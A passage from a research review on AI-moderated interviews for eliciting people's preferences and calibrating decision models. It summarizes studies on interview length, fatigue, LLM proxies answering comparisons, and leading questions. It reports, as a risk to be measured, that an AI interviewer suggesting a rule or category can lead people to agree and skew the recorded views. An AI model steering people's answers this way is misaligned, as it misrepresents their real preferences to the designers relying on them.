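| Full interview | 40.0% |
| Nothing about the person | 39.2% |
| Most common answer among the other participants | 40.7% |

Follow-up questions tailored to each person were no more useful than a fixed set. For 85% of the wrong predictions on multiple-choice questions, a second language model found nothing in the transcript that distinguished the person's answer from the alternatives. People had talked about their values and fears, but rarely about how they would settle a particular trade-off.

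The interviews covered ten general areas of psychology, so an interview focused on food donations would probably be more informative on that topic. Su and colleagues recommend short scenarios that resemble the decisions the model will have to predict. Using them would make the interview more like a set of comparisons.

In *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration* (2026), Deng, Liu and colleagues randomly assigned people to either an AI-led interview or a fixed set of questions. The AI interviews produced longer and deeper answers, but models built from them were no better at predicting people's reactions to advertisements and product claims than models built from the fixed questions. Both led to better predictions than demographic information alone.

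Interviews can also be tiring. *AI Conversational Interviewing* (2026) reports that many respondents preferred a standard survey after trying both, particularly if they had typed their answers. In long text interviews, their messages became steadily shorter.

A designer still has to turn the conversation into a decision model. In *LLM-Powered Preference Elicitation in Combinatorial Assignment* (2025), a language model answered about 300 comparisons on behalf of each student. It was less accurate when the comparisons depended on numerical trade-offs, which a decision model of poverty and travel time must get right. Newer language models may do better, but they can't recover a trade-off that the person never expressed.

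### When the interviewer suggests the rule

If an interviewer proposes a rule, the person may agree with it without revealing how they decide. *SparkMe* (2026) defines a leading question as one that introduces new content, contains a presupposition or evaluates the person's answer. If the volunteer has said only that she chose B, "So you put the poorest area first?" is a leading question, but "What made you choose B?" is not.

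People may accept a suggestion just to be agreeable. In *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing* (2025), a chatbot suggested categories for people's answers and asked them to confirm. More answers ended up in the wrong categories, probably because people were being agreeable. A volunteer could confirm a suggested rule about poverty in the same way, and the designer would then record it as her stated view.

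Li and colleagues looked for this kind of influence by comparing the test answers of people who had talked to GPT-4 with those of people who had only written a paragraph. The share answering "yes" to each question was similar in both groups. But an interviewer that builds on each person's first answer could lead some people to give more weight to poverty and others to give more weight to short drives, without changing the overall share. To detect this, researchers could randomly vary which rule the interviewer suggests to people with similar first answers, then see whether their later choices follow the suggestion.
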